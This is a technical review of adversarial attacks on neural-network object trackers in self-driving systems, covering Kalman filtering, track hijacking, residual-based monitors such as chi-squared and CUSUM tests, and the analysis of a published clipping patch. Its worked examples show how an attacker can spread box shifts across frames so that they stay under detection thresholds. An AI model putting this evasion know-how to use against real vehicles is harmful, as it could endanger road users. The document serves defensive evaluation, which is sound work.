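# Uncertainty monitoring and filtering defences for neural-network object tracking under adversarial perturbation

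## How a detector and a filter produce a track, and where an attacker can interfere

Object tracking means working out, from video or other sensor data, which objects are present, where each one is, and which sightings at different moments belong to the same object. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems all use it. One image gives a car's position, but measuring its speed and heading requires following it over many images. A vehicle's planning software needs that speed and heading to predict where the car will be a second later.

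Most trackers on vehicles take their input from a neural network that finds objects in each image. An attacker can alter the image to make the network miss a car, put it in the wrong place or report one where the road is empty. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and it is sometimes too slight for a person to notice.

Research has taken two approaches to protecting the track. Monitors run beside the detector or the tracker and raise an alarm when the detector's uncertainty is high or its output is inconsistent over time. Filters and sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors or observers into one estimate) limit how far a corrupted detection moves the track, with or without an alarm.

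### From image to track

The usual design is tracking-by-detection. A detector finds objects in each frame, and a separate tracker links them over time. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, contrast this with joint designs, in which one network does both jobs. The reference version of tracking-by-detection is SORT, introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016). *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) still treated SORT as the foundation of the trackers it compared.

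In each video frame, the detector reports detections, each with a box, a class (such as "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tracker discards those with low scores; SORT, which tracked pedestrians, kept person detections with a probability above 50 percent. For example, a car in a video of 30 frames a second might have a box 100 pixels wide that was centred at horizontal position 400 in the last frame and has been moving right by 5 pixels a frame. The tracker predicts a centre at 405 for the current frame, and the detector reports a box of the same size centred at 407.

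The tracker has to decide whether this is the same car. SORT decides by box overlap alone, ignoring appearance. It computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An offset of 2 pixels gives 98/102, or 0.96, while 50 pixels gives 0.33 and 100 pixels gives zero.

When several cars are close together, matching the pair with the most overlap first can lead to a lower total overlap. Suppose track A overlaps detection 1 by 0.8 and detection 2 by 0.7, while track B overlaps detection 1 by 0.7 and detection 2 by only 0.1. Pairing A with 1 leaves B with 2, for a total of 0.9. The Hungarian algorithm (1955) finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, which is A with 2 and B with 1, at 1.4. The tracker then applies a gate, rejecting any pair whose overlap is below a set minimum. Some later trackers, such as Deep SORT,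 also compare appearance, using a second neural network to turn each box's contents into a list of numbers.

A detection that matches no track may be a new object, so SORT opens a provisional track with zero velocity. It confirms the track only after more matches, to avoid treating a single false detection as an object. The number of frames required is called the confirmation count. When no detection matches an existing track, the tracker carries the track forward on prediction alone, which *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) calls a dummy update. If the track goes unmatched for a set number of consecutive frames, called the deletion age, the tracker drops it.

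Published settings for these two numbers differ widely. SORT used a deletion age of one frame in all its experiments, partly because its motion model predicts poorly over longer gaps. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite a recommendation of two seconds' worth of frames for deletion and a fifth of a second's worth for confirmation, or 60 and 6 frames at 30 frames a second. They add that deployed systems often use smaller values. The difficulty of a hiding attack depends largely on the deletion age. At a deletion age of 60, an attacker who only makes the car disappear has to keep it hidden for 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops it, compared with one frame under SORT's setting.

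### The Kalman filter

Once the tracker has accepted a match, it has to combine the predicted position (405) with the detected one (407). Most trackers of this type use a Kalman filter, a recursive method that alternates between a prediction and a correction. The filter keeps a state for each track. In SORT that state is

$$x = [u, v, s, a, \dot u, \dot v, \dot s]^\top$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, $s$ is its area, $a$ is its ratio of width to height, and the dotted letters are the rates of change of the first three. SORT treats the ratio as constant.

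The prediction step has two equations. *Flame quality monitoring of flare stack based on deep visual features* (2024) gives them for a SORT tracker with an extra term for known commands, which drops out when the tracker has no control over the car it follows:

$$\hat x_{t|t-1} = F\,\hat x_{t-1|t-1}$$

$$P_{t|t-1} = F\,P_{t-1|t-1}\,F^\top + Q$$

The correction step compares the prediction with the new detection and moves the state part of the way towards it:

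$$y_t = z_t - H\,\hat x_{t|t-1}$$

$$S_t = H\,P_{t|t-1}\,H^\top + R$$

$$K_t = P_{t|t-1}\,H^\top S_t^{-1}$$

$$\hat x_{t|t} = \hat x_{t|t-1} + K_t\,y_t$$

$$P_{t|t} = (I - K_t H)\,P_{t|t-1}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\hat x_{t|t-1}$ is the estimate of the state at frame $t$ from detections up to frame $t-1$, and $\hat x_{t|t}$ is the estimate after the detection of frame $t$ has come in.
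- $F$ is the motion model. In SORT it adds one frame's worth of velocity to the position and leaves the velocity alone.
- $P$ is the covariance of the estimate, a matrix that expresses how far off the state may be. The superscript $\top$ marks a transposed matrix.
- $Q$, the process noise covariance, allows for real motion that departs from the model, such as braking.
- $z_t$ is the detection, and $H$ is the matrix that picks out of the state the quantities that a detection measures.
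- $y_t$ is the residual, also called the innovation: the gap between detection and prediction. $S_t$ is the covariance that the filter assigns to that gap.
- $R$ is the measurement noise covariance, the setting for how inaccurate detections usually are.
- $K_t$ is the Kalman gain, which fixes how much of the residual goes into the new state, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The update of the state has not changed since SORT: *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (2026) gives the same equation.

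With a single coordinate, the gain reduces to $P/(P+R)$. If the car's predicted position has a variance $P$ of 4 square pixels and $R$ is also 4, the gain is 0.5 and the new estimate is 406. Lowering $R$ to 1 raises the gain to 0.8 and the estimate to 406.6. If $R$ is 36, the gain is only 0.1 and the estimate stays close to the prediction, at 405.2. Engineers tune $R$ to their detector's ordinary errors, and Jia and colleagues give the usual range as 0.01 to 10.

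Detections do not include velocity, so the filter estimates it from successive positions. A displaced detection therefore changes where the filter places the car in later frames as well as in the current one. The filter is guaranteed to be the best linear estimator only when errors average zero and have a known covariance, and errors an attacker chooses need not satisfy either condition.

Instead of gating on box overlap, a tracker can use the covariance $S_t$ to gate on the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is $y_t^\top S_t^{-1} y_t$. This distance measures the residual in units of its expected spread, so a 10-pixel gap gives a much larger distance on a long-established, steady track than on a track that is one frame old.

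### What an attacker knows, changes and wants

Papers on attacks are hard to compare unless we know what access the attacker had. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture, weights and gradients, and can calculate which changes to the input do most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods for this case. The attacker can send images to the system and read the boxes and scores it returns, or build the perturbation on a substitute network and rely on weaknesses the two networks share. Sending queries takes time and risks discovery. The survey also includes a gray-box class for partial knowledge, and gives the example of an attacker who knows a defence's architecture but not its parameters.

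That last case raises the question of whether an attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For defences, this distinction matters more than the other labels do. Catching attacks designed without that knowledge is a fairly weak test of a monitor, even if the attacker had white-box access to the detector.

Attacks come in four main forms. The first perturbs the whole image but changes no pixel value by more than a budget $\epsilon$. If $x$ is now the image and $\delta$ the change, the network receives $x + \delta$. Wu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8, about 3 percent of the range if they use the usual scale of 0 to 255. In the standard version, the attacker computes a new $\delta$ for every image, which for a tracker means every frame. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$, learned from sample images and added to every frame. Both the survey and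 Wu and colleagues report that it is usually weaker, but it is arguably the more practical threat for video because the attacker needs no further access to the network once the perturbation exists.

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small region. The patch can be printed and stuck on an object, where it has to work despite changes in light, distance and viewing angle, and despite the limits of the printer. Many results, however, come from patches added digitally. Jia and colleagues, for example, inserted theirs on the backs of cars in recorded video.

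An attacker can bypass the camera by transmitting signals that add LiDAR points or radar echoes for an object that does not exist. LiDAR measures distance with infrared laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, while radar uses radio waves to measure range and velocity. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025 and found that most dealt with a single type of sensor.

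An attacker may want to hide an object, invent one, shift one or have it misclassified. Nguyen and colleagues add the goal of slowing the system down by flooding it with candidate boxes. The tracker responds very differently to the four main goals. If a car is hidden, its track coasts until it reaches the deletion age. An invented car has to persist for the whole confirmation count. A tracker that handles only certain classes may drop a misclassified car at once, but the same restriction can also help the defender. Many of the false boxes that Wu and colleagues produced with their universal perturbation were labelled "bird" and "chair", which a vehicle tracker would often filter out.

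Neither threshold prevents an attacker from shifting a box. A box displaced by a modest amount still falls inside the gate, so the tracker matches it and updates the filter as normal. Jia and colleagues' attack, track hijacking, exploits this. For a few frames, it makes the detector miss the true box and report a displaced one, which gives the track a false velocity. When the attack stops, the detector finds the real car again, but the track has moved too far for the two to match. The false track then remains until its deletion age, two seconds at the recommended setting, while the real car has no track until it meets the confirmation count, which takes a further 0.2 seconds. Both settings are meant to protect the tracker from ordinary detector errors, but here they prolong the harm.

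### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data of the right kind would reduce it. Researchers often estimate it from the disagreement between several models or several passes of one model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself, such as a car partly hidden by fog, and more training data does not remove it. Both differ from the detector's confidence score, which can be high on a perturbed image even when the output is wrong.

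### Where a defence can act

A defender can step in at five points along the pipeline.

| Stage | How an attacker interferes | What a defence can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Perturbs pixels, adds a patch, transmits false LiDAR or radar returns | Clean or screen the data before the detector runs |
| Detector output | Hides, invents, shifts or relabels boxes | Raise an alarm on high uncertainty or on sudden changes between frames |
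| Matching | Keeps a false box inside the gate | Narrow the gate, or compare appearance as well as position |
| Filter update | Supplies residuals that all push the same way | Raise $R$ for doubtful detections, or cap the effect of a large residual |
| Fusion | Deceives several sensors together, or exploits the rule for settling disagreements | Compare sensors or observers and give less weight to the one that disagrees |

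Most of these measures make tracking worse on clean data. A narrow gate that excludes displaced boxes also excludes the true box of a car that brakes hard. A larger $R$ slows the response to both false detections and real manoeuvres. A longer deletion age makes it harder to hide an object but also makes phantom tracks last longer. An evaluation that reports only results under attack therefore omits information a buyer would want.

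The two main types of fusion are early and late. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before a network processes either. Late fusion combines finished detections, such as a LiDAR box and a camera box that overlap enough in the image to be treated as one object. People usually present both as safeguards because an attacker has more sensors to deceive. Khan and colleagues argue that attackers can also exploit the algorithm that reconciles conflicting sensors, and they count only a few studies that examine this.

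### Measuring damage and detection

The most common score for a tracker is multiple object tracking accuracy, or MOTA. In each frame the scorer pairs the tracker's boxes with the true boxes, one to one, accepting a pair only above a minimum overlap (often an IoU of 0.5). *MOTChallenge* (2020), which describes the field's best-known benchmark, gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (FN_t + FP_t + IDSW_t)}{\sum_t GT_t}$$

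where, in frame $t$, $FN$ counts true objects that the tracker missed, $FP$ counts boxes that correspond to no true object, $IDSW$ counts identity switches and $GT$ counts true objects. An identity switch occurs when a true object's matched box carries a different identity from the one it carried at its previous match.

A ten-frame clip with two cars in every frame has 20 true boxes. Without an attack, the tracker misses a car twice and reports one false box, so it makes three errors and MOTA is $1 - 3/20 = 0.85$. If an attacker hides one car for five more frames and it returns under a new identity, the five extra misses and one identity switch raise the total to nine errors, and MOTA falls to 0.55. If the attacker instead causes five phantom boxes in each of eight frames, the total is 43 errors and MOTA is $1 - 43/20 = -1.15$.

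MOTA can go negative because nothing limits the number of false boxes. Without false boxes it cannot fall below zero, even if an attack hides every object, because each true object in a frame contributes at most one miss or one switch. In the worst case Wu and colleagues report, −772.6 percent, the tracker must have output at least 7.7 false boxes for every true one, so the score is a poor measure of how well it followed any particular car.

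MOTA has the opposite weakness, because a quiet attack barely lowers it. In a ten-second clip with ten cars, or 3,000 true boxes, hijacking one track at the recommended settings might produce about 60 false boxes, 6 misses and one identity switch. That lowers MOTA by about two percentage points, even though the following vehicle's tracker has reported a phantom car cutting in for two seconds. MOTA also depends heavily on the detector. In 2016, replacing an older detector with a neural one raised SORT's MOTA from 15.1 to 34.0 percent on validation videos, with no change to the tracker.

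Two other scores give identity more weight. IDF1 pairs whole tracks with whole true trajectories, one to one, and then counts boxes. Boxes on the paired stretches are identity true positives ($IDTP$), and the leftovers are identity false positives ($IDFP$) and identity false negatives ($IDFN$):

$$\mathrm{IDF1} = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}$$

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed higher order tracking accuracy because, in their analysis, MOTA overweights detection and IDF1 overweights association. For one overlap threshold $\alpha$ the score is

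$$\mathrm{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\mathrm{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \mathrm{AssA}_\alpha}$$

Detection accuracy (DetA) is the number of matched boxes divided by the sum of matched, missed and false boxes. Association accuracy (AssA) measures how well tracks coincide with true trajectories over the whole video. Each matched box is scored by the number of frames in which its track and its true trajectory match, divided by that number plus the number of boxes that belong to only one of the two. AssA is the average of these scores over all matched boxes, and the final HOTA is the average over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

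MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA can score the same fault very differently. Suppose a tracker follows a single car perfectly for ten frames, except that it gives the car a new identity after the fifth. MOTA counts one error in ten frames and gives 0.90. IDF1 can match only one of the two five-frame tracks to the car and gives 0.50. HOTA combines perfect detection with an association accuracy of one half and gives 0.71. The right metric depends on the use. Luiten and colleagues remark that a driving assistance system needs above all to detect every pedestrian without reporting any that aren't there, and that linking detections over time may matter less.

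Monitors output alarms, so they need other measures. The true alarm rate is the share of attacked frames (or clips) that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean frames that do. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means 18 false alarms a minute, so a rate that looks small may be unusable on a road. What a paper counts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues define a false positive rate for the detector's boxes that divides by false positives plus true negatives. It isn't obvious how many true negatives an image contains, because there are so many places where the detector could have reported a box and did not.

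Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Plotting the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The area is convenient for comparing monitors, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so a monitor with an area of 0.95 can still miss most attacks at the low false alarm rates required in a vehicle.

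The last measure is the number of attacked frames needed to lose a track. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target's correct detection no longer matches any existing track after the attack stops. They record the smallest number of frames that achieves this, which averaged two to three in their 2019 tests. Of all these measures, this one comes closest to what a filtering defence is supposed to change. It also depends on $R$, the gate, the frame rate and the direction of the push, since a displacement against the car's own motion breaks the match sooner than one along it. Counts from different papers are comparable only if these settings are the same.

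## What a Kalman filter does with a false detection

The Kalman filter's update equations don't limit how far one detection can move a track. At a gain of 0.5, a detection 10 centimetres from the prediction moves the track 5 centimetres, and one a metre away moves it half a metre. The only limit is the gate, which engineers keep fairly wide to allow for real manoeuvres.

If a tracker accepts any overlap of 0.3 or more, a box 1.9 metres wide can move 1.02 metres sideways from the predicted box before the tracker rejects it. An attacker can therefore choose any sideways residual up to about a metre, and the filter will apply the same gain to it as to a genuine detection.

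### One shifted box and two seconds of hiding

Suppose the position gain is 0.5, the velocity gain is 0.1 per frame and frames arrive 0.1 seconds apart. If an attacker shifts a car's box sideways by 1 m in a single frame, the 1 m residual adds an error of 0.5 m to the track's position and 0.1 m per frame, or 1 m/s, to its velocity.

The attacker then hides the car for 2 seconds. The track coasts at the false velocity and drifts another 2 m, so four-fifths of the total 2.5 m error builds up after the false detection has gone.

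An obvious defence is to clip the residual, so that the filter uses at most 0.2 m of it. The single shift then produces errors of 0.1 m in position and 0.2 m/s in velocity, and after the same 2 seconds the track is 0.5 m off instead of 2.5 m.

The attacker can respond with several small residuals, such as five in a row of 0.2 m each, which the clip leaves unchanged. Because the track is already drifting towards the false boxes, the attacker has to place each box further from the car than the last, at 0.20, 0.32, 0.46, 0.62 and 0.80 m. By the fifth frame the track is wrong by 0.7 m in position and 1 m/s in velocity, and after the car has been hidden for 2 seconds the position error is 2.7 m. This is larger than the error the single 1 m shift caused in the unprotected filter, although every false box was less than 1 m from the car.

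| Attack before 2 s of hiding | Filter | Position error when hiding starts | Velocity error | Position error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift of 1 m | Ordinary | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m |
| One shift of 1 m | Clipped at 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m |
| Five residuals of 0.2 m | Ordinary or clipped | 0.7 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.7 m |

The general rule for $n$ successive residuals of size $c$ followed by $m$ hidden frames, with position gain $k_p$ and velocity gain $k_v$, is

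$$\text{error} = c\left[k_p\,n + k_v\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + k_v\,n\,m\right]$$

Clipping lowers $c$. It does nothing about $n$, the number of frames the attacker can corrupt, or about $m$, which the deletion age limits.

Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, exploited this accumulation in a driving simulator. They altered the camera measurements entering a filter that also received unaltered radar data, and capped the change at each step. The attack produced the warning light they wanted when it had 25 steps (1.25 seconds) of preparation, but failed with none. Because they edited the filter's input numbers directly, the result does not show whether a perturbed image could produce the same sequence of measurements.

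### Raising an alarm on the residual

A monitor can use the same residual to raise an alarm. The usual statistic, $d_t$, is the squared Mahalanobis distance that some trackers use for gating. If the motion model is right and all noise is Gaussian, $d_t$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each measured coordinate. The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever $d_t$ exceeds a threshold. For one coordinate, a threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm on 1 percent of clean frames. An attacker who knows this threshold can avoid the alarm by keeping residuals below 2.58 standard deviations.

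This test judges each frame alone. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - b)$$

The CUSUM test raises an alarm when the running total $C_t$ passes a threshold $\tau$, and then resets the total to zero. The constant $b$ has to be larger than the usual value of $d_t$, or the total climbs on clean data until it causes a false alarm. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, worked out how to set $b$ and $\tau$ for a required false alarm rate. They compared the two tests under "zero-alarm" attacks, which keep the statistic just below the threshold, and judged each test by how much damage such an attack could do.

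Applying that measure to the worked example shows how much memory helps a tracker. Suppose the residual's standard deviation is 0.1 m, with $b = 2$ and $\tau = 8$. The values of $b$ and $\tau$ are illustrative and not tuned to match the chi-squared test's false alarm rate. An attacker who spreads the push evenly over $n$ frames can keep $d_t$ at $b + \tau/n$ without an alarm. The table gives the largest residual that passes each test and the position error after 2 seconds of hiding.

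| Frames shifted | Chi-squared: residual | Chi-squared: final error | CUSUM: residual | CUSUM: final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 m | 0.6 m | 0.32 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 | 0.26 m | 2.0 m | 0.22 m | 1.7 m |
| 5 | 0.26 m | 3.5 m | 0.19 m | 2.6 m |
| 10 | 0.26 m | 7.6 m | 0.17 m | 4.9 m |

The cumulative test (CUSUM) has memory, which helps against long attacks. Over one frame it is more permissive than the test without memory, and over three frames the difference is small. Jia and colleagues needed to attack only two or three frames on average to make the tracker lose a track, so CUSUM helps least against the short attacks that matter for hijacking. Running both tests together would at least remove CUSUM's weakness on single frames.

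A windowed chi-squared test adds up the last few values of $d_t$ and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution that has more degrees of freedom. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths liked it because it uses history and is still easy to analyse (*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, 2017). With a ten-frame window and a 1 percent false alarm rate, a steady push has to stay below 0.15 m to avoid an alarm, which is close to the CUSUM figure for ten frames.

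All these tests square the residual and so discard its direction, even though a consistent direction is the clearest sign of a steady push. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) instead checks the residuals' signs for non-random behaviour, and simulates this detector alongside a CUSUM test. Evidence from signs alone builds slowly, because a healthy filter produces five residuals in a row with the same sign one time in 16, and ten in a row one time in 512.

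Summing the residuals, which uses both their sign and size, detects the attack much better. The sum of five normal residuals has a standard deviation of 0.22 m, so a total as large as the 1 m in the worked attack would arise by chance about once in 130,000 trials. A sum of squares as large as the one from the same five residuals would arise about once in 800.

Real cars also produce runs of residuals on one side, because a filter that assumes constant velocity lags behind any car that accelerates. With the gains used here, an acceleration of 2 m/s², which is ordinary braking or a brisk lane change, causes a steady residual of 0.2 m. The five-frame attack produces the same signal, so no threshold on the residual will separate the two. A better motion model might reduce the problem, but it can't predict when a driver will brake.

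The tests also have nothing to measure while the car is hidden, because a missing detection produces no residual. In the worked example, the track's error grows from 0.7 m to 2.7 m during those 2 seconds without adding anything to $d_t$ or $C_t$. Only a monitor that treats the disappearance as suspicious could respond.

### Attacks that no residual test can find

Control theorists have shown that no statistic can catch every harmful attack when the attacker has full control of a sensor. Bai and Gupta (2014), in *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor*, studied the simplest case, a single quantity $x$ that is multiplied by a constant $a$ at each step and then disturbed by noise. Their argument rests on the fact that a detector can only compare the residuals it receives with the distribution they have when there is no attack. If an attack produces residuals with exactly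 that distribution, no test on them can do better than guessing.

Such attacks are easy to construct. In one of their examples, the attacker reverses the sign of every measurement. This reverses the filter's estimate and every residual, but the distribution of the residuals doesn't change because it is a Gaussian centred on zero. In another, the attacker knows nothing about the true state, but simulates a copy of the system with its own random noise and reports measurements of the copy. The tracking equivalent is a phantom car that starts where the real one was and then follows a plausible path somewhere else.

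The damage depends on $|a|$. If $|a| < 1$, the quantity decays towards zero and the error stays finite. If $|a| \geq 1$, the error grows without limit in both examples. A tracker's constant-velocity model is in the second group, because neither velocity nor an error in velocity decays by itself in that model.

Bai and Gupta then restricted themselves to decaying systems and asked how much worse things get if the attacker accepts some risk of detection, measured by a number $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the pixel budget of an image attack). For an attacker who knows nothing about the state, and for $a$ between 0 and 1, their bound on the mean squared error simplifies to

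$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{1-a^2} + \frac{K^2(1+2\epsilon)\,\sigma_y^2}{(1-a)^2}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the process noise, $\sigma_y^2$ is the normal variance of the residual and $K$ is the gain. The first term is the error of having no real measurements at all. The second comes from a constant residual $y$, which pushes the estimate until it settles at $Ky/(1-a)$. With $a$ at 0.9 that is ten times the correction from one frame, and with $a$ at 0.99 it is a hundred times. The attack that reaches the bound is therefore the same steady push as in the worked example. It escapes only a weak test, roughly one on the average squared residual, and a glance at the signs would reveal it.

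*On Kalman Filtering with Compromised Sensors* (Bai, Gupta and Pasqualetti, 2017) treats sensor attacks more fully. According to *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, it seeks the optimal attack through falsified measurements. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017), covers falsified control inputs and defines stealth in a way that applies to every possible detector. Under this definition, an attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector that reliably catches it can make its false alarm probability shrink faster than $e^{-\epsilon k}$ over $k$ observations.

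For a steady Gaussian residual shifted by $\mu$ standard deviations, the best achievable rate is $\mu^2/2$. A shift of half a standard deviation gives a rate of 0.125, and a defender who wants a false alarm probability of one in a million needs about 110 frames of data. A shift of two standard deviations gives a rate of 2 and needs about 7 frames. These frame counts are rough because the rates are long-run rates, but they show that a brief hijack can be over before the defender has enough evidence to detect it.

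*Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* characterises the set of states and estimation errors that an attacker can produce without setting off a chi-squared detector. An attacker who controls enough sensors can do serious damage undetected, whatever the detector, so *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) limits the time available to the attacker by authenticating some of the messages. In three automotive case studies, control stayed satisfactory with fewer than 10 percent of messages authenticated.

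That remedy works against someone who tampers with messages between a sensor and a computer, but it would not help against a patch on a car, because the camera would authenticate the corrupted image as its own. Work on detecting the steady push has continued. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), for example, uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

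All of this theory assumes the attacker has more control than an image attack usually provides. Perturbing an image moves a box by an amount that varies with distance, lighting and the detector's noise, so few attackers could set a residual to exactly 1.9 standard deviations. The results are therefore upper limits on the harm. The theory also assumes linear models with known noise, whereas a neural detector's errors change from scene to scene.

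### Pan and colleagues' patch

Even if alarms can't stop a patient attacker, the filter can still limit the effect of each frame. In *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) showed in simulation that hijacking also worked against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and then added clipping to the update step. They attribute the weakness to two properties of the Kalman filter. It assumes Gaussian errors, but an attacker's errors need not be Gaussian. They also say the filter gives more weight to the detection as the residual grows.

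That last claim is wrong for the standard linear filter. The gain depends on $P$, $H$ and $R$, and the formula for it in Pan and colleagues' own appendix doesn't include the residual. Ma and colleagues point out that the covariance doesn't depend on the measurements and can be computed beforehand, so the gain can be too. The correction grows in proportion to the residual.

The gain does change when detections go missing, because a track becomes less certain as it coasts. If $P$ rises from 4 to 12 square pixels while $R$ stays at 4, the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the next detection has more influence regardless of its distance from the prediction. The mistake affects the explanation much more than the remedy, because even with a fixed gain, a large enough residual can move the estimate any distance.

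The patch adds five steps to the tracker.

1. For each matched detection, it stores the residual in a buffer, with separate values for each axis. All tracks share the buffer.
2. It removes outliers by keeping only the values between a lower quantile and the matching upper quantile, so that an attacker's shifted boxes don't inflate the record of what is normal.
3. It discards the oldest values once the buffer is full, which lets the record follow changes in driving conditions.
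4. It fits a Gamma distribution to the values for each axis and takes the 95 percent quantile as that axis's threshold.
5. It cuts any new residual above the threshold down to the threshold, keeping the direction, and leaves smaller residuals alone.

In the worked example, clipping a 1 m residual to 0.2 m reduces the effective gain from 0.5 to 0.1. Raising $R$ ninefold for that frame would have the same effect on position, so the patch closely resembles schemes that adjust $R$ according to the detector's uncertainty.

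The shared buffer makes sense in traffic, where one attacked car contributes few of the values. On an empty road with a single car ahead, every value comes from that car, so an attacker with enough time might gradually raise the threshold, which Pan and colleagues don't test.

### The three propositions

Pan and colleagues analyse an attacker who shifts a box by $\lambda$ in a share $s$ of $T$ frames and hides it in a share $h$. They state the following propositions, where $c$ is the clipping threshold.

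- Without the patch, the largest deviation grows as $(\lambda/\beta)\,\Theta(e^{-\beta sT})\,hT$. Here $\beta$ is a constant for how quickly the filter corrects its errors, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The worst attack does all its shifting immediately before the hiding.
- With the patch and no attack, the track is identical to the unpatched one, with probability 1.
- With the patch and an attack, the deviation grows as in the first proposition but with $c$ in place of $\lambda$, so the patch reduces it by the ratio $c/\lambda$.

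The result for a single shifted frame matches the third proposition. The threshold of 0.2 m is one fifth of the 1 m shift, and the error after hiding falls to one fifth of its original value, from 2.5 m to 0.5 m.

The proposition doesn't hold for longer attacks. Suppose an attacker reports the box 1 m to the side for five frames and then hides the car for 2 seconds. The proposition implies a final error of about 0.7 m. In the ordinary filter, the residual shrinks as the track approaches the false box, and the final error is 3.4 m. In the patched filter, all five residuals exceed 0.2 m, the patch clips each one, and the final error is 2.7 m.

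The constant $\beta$ doesn't fit a clipped filter. It describes a filter whose corrections grow with its error, which is how an ordinary filter recovers. In a clipped filter, every correction above the threshold is the same size. The proof also leaves out the frames in which clipping occurs, on the grounds that they have "zero measure", but those frames are the ones that matter under a strong attack.

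The exponential factor has a smaller problem. As printed, it implies that an attacker who shifts more frames does less damage. Integrating the shift over the attacked frames gives $1 - e^{-\beta sT}$, which correctly rises with the number of frames shifted. The ratio $c/\lambda$ is a fair guide to a one-frame attack, but the published proofs don't justify the word "certifiable".

### Results on recorded driving

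The experiments ran four trackers on 21 sequences from KITTI, a benchmark of recorded driving. The tracker from Jia and colleagues' study and Apollo's camera tracker follow boxes in the image. AB3DMOT, an academic baseline, and Apollo's LiDAR tracker follow boxes in three dimensions. Pan and colleagues reimplemented the Apollo trackers to run outside the full driving system. For the three-dimensional trackers, the attack searched for the largest sideways shift that would still match in the first attacked frame, then hid the car for at most five frames.

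| Tracker | Largest deviation, unpatched → patched | Average deviation | Average lost frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues' 2D | 413 → 196 pixels | 30.85 → 25.69 pixels | 237.62 → 248.19 |
| Apollo 2D | 126 → 91 pixels | 37.20 → 27.05 pixels | 2.60 → 1.05 |
| AB3DMOT | 1.71 → 0.58 m | 0.27 → 0.09 m | 49.00 → 47.52 |
| Apollo 3D | 4.53 → 0.30 m | 0.79 → 0.05 m | 0.10 → 0.10 |

The patch's gains are large in three dimensions but modest in the image, where a worst case of 196 pixels is still a serious error. The patch keeps the track nearer the car, but for three of the four trackers it barely changed the number of lost frames, the extra frames in which the target's track had no match.

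Pan and colleagues use four thresholds to decide which deviations are dangerous. A deviation of 0.895 m puts a car off the road on a local street, and 1.945 m does so on a highway. A deviation of 2.405 m puts it in the wrong lane of traffic on a local street, and 2.855 m does so on a highway. By this standard, the attack's success rate on both three-dimensional trackers fell to zero.

The figures come from a study of satellite-navigation spoofing, which concerned a vehicle's error about its own position. It is unclear whether they suit errors about another object's position. If a car in the next lane falsely appeared to drift by half a metre, that might trigger braking. The standard also overstates the danger to AB3DMOT, whose worst unpatched deviation of 1.71 m exceeded only the lowest of the four figures.

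A more important gap is that the attack was not adaptive. It made one large shift, the case clipping handles best, and hid the car for half a second, or five frames at KITTI's ten frames a second. With the gains of the worked example and 2 seconds of hiding, residuals that just pass a 0.2 m clip move the track by more than 0.895 m after two frames, 1.945 m after four, 2.405 m after five and 2.855 m after six. Pan and colleagues concede that a stronger attacker might get past the patch, but their example is an attacker who controls several objects at once.

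### The cost in normal driving

The second proposition, that the patch leaves clean tracking unchanged, can't be strictly true, because a 95 percent threshold clips about 5 percent of normal residuals on each axis. If the three axes are independent, about 14 percent of detections will have at least one coordinate clipped. Removing outliers before setting the threshold can raise that share. If the patch drops the largest 5 percent and the smallest 5 percent of values, the 95th percentile of what remains is the 90.5th percentile of the original data, although fitting a smooth distribution may restore part of the tail.

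The proof again relies on zero measure, since the clipped frames are discrete points in continuous time. But all camera frames are discrete points in time, so the same reasoning would also remove the attack.

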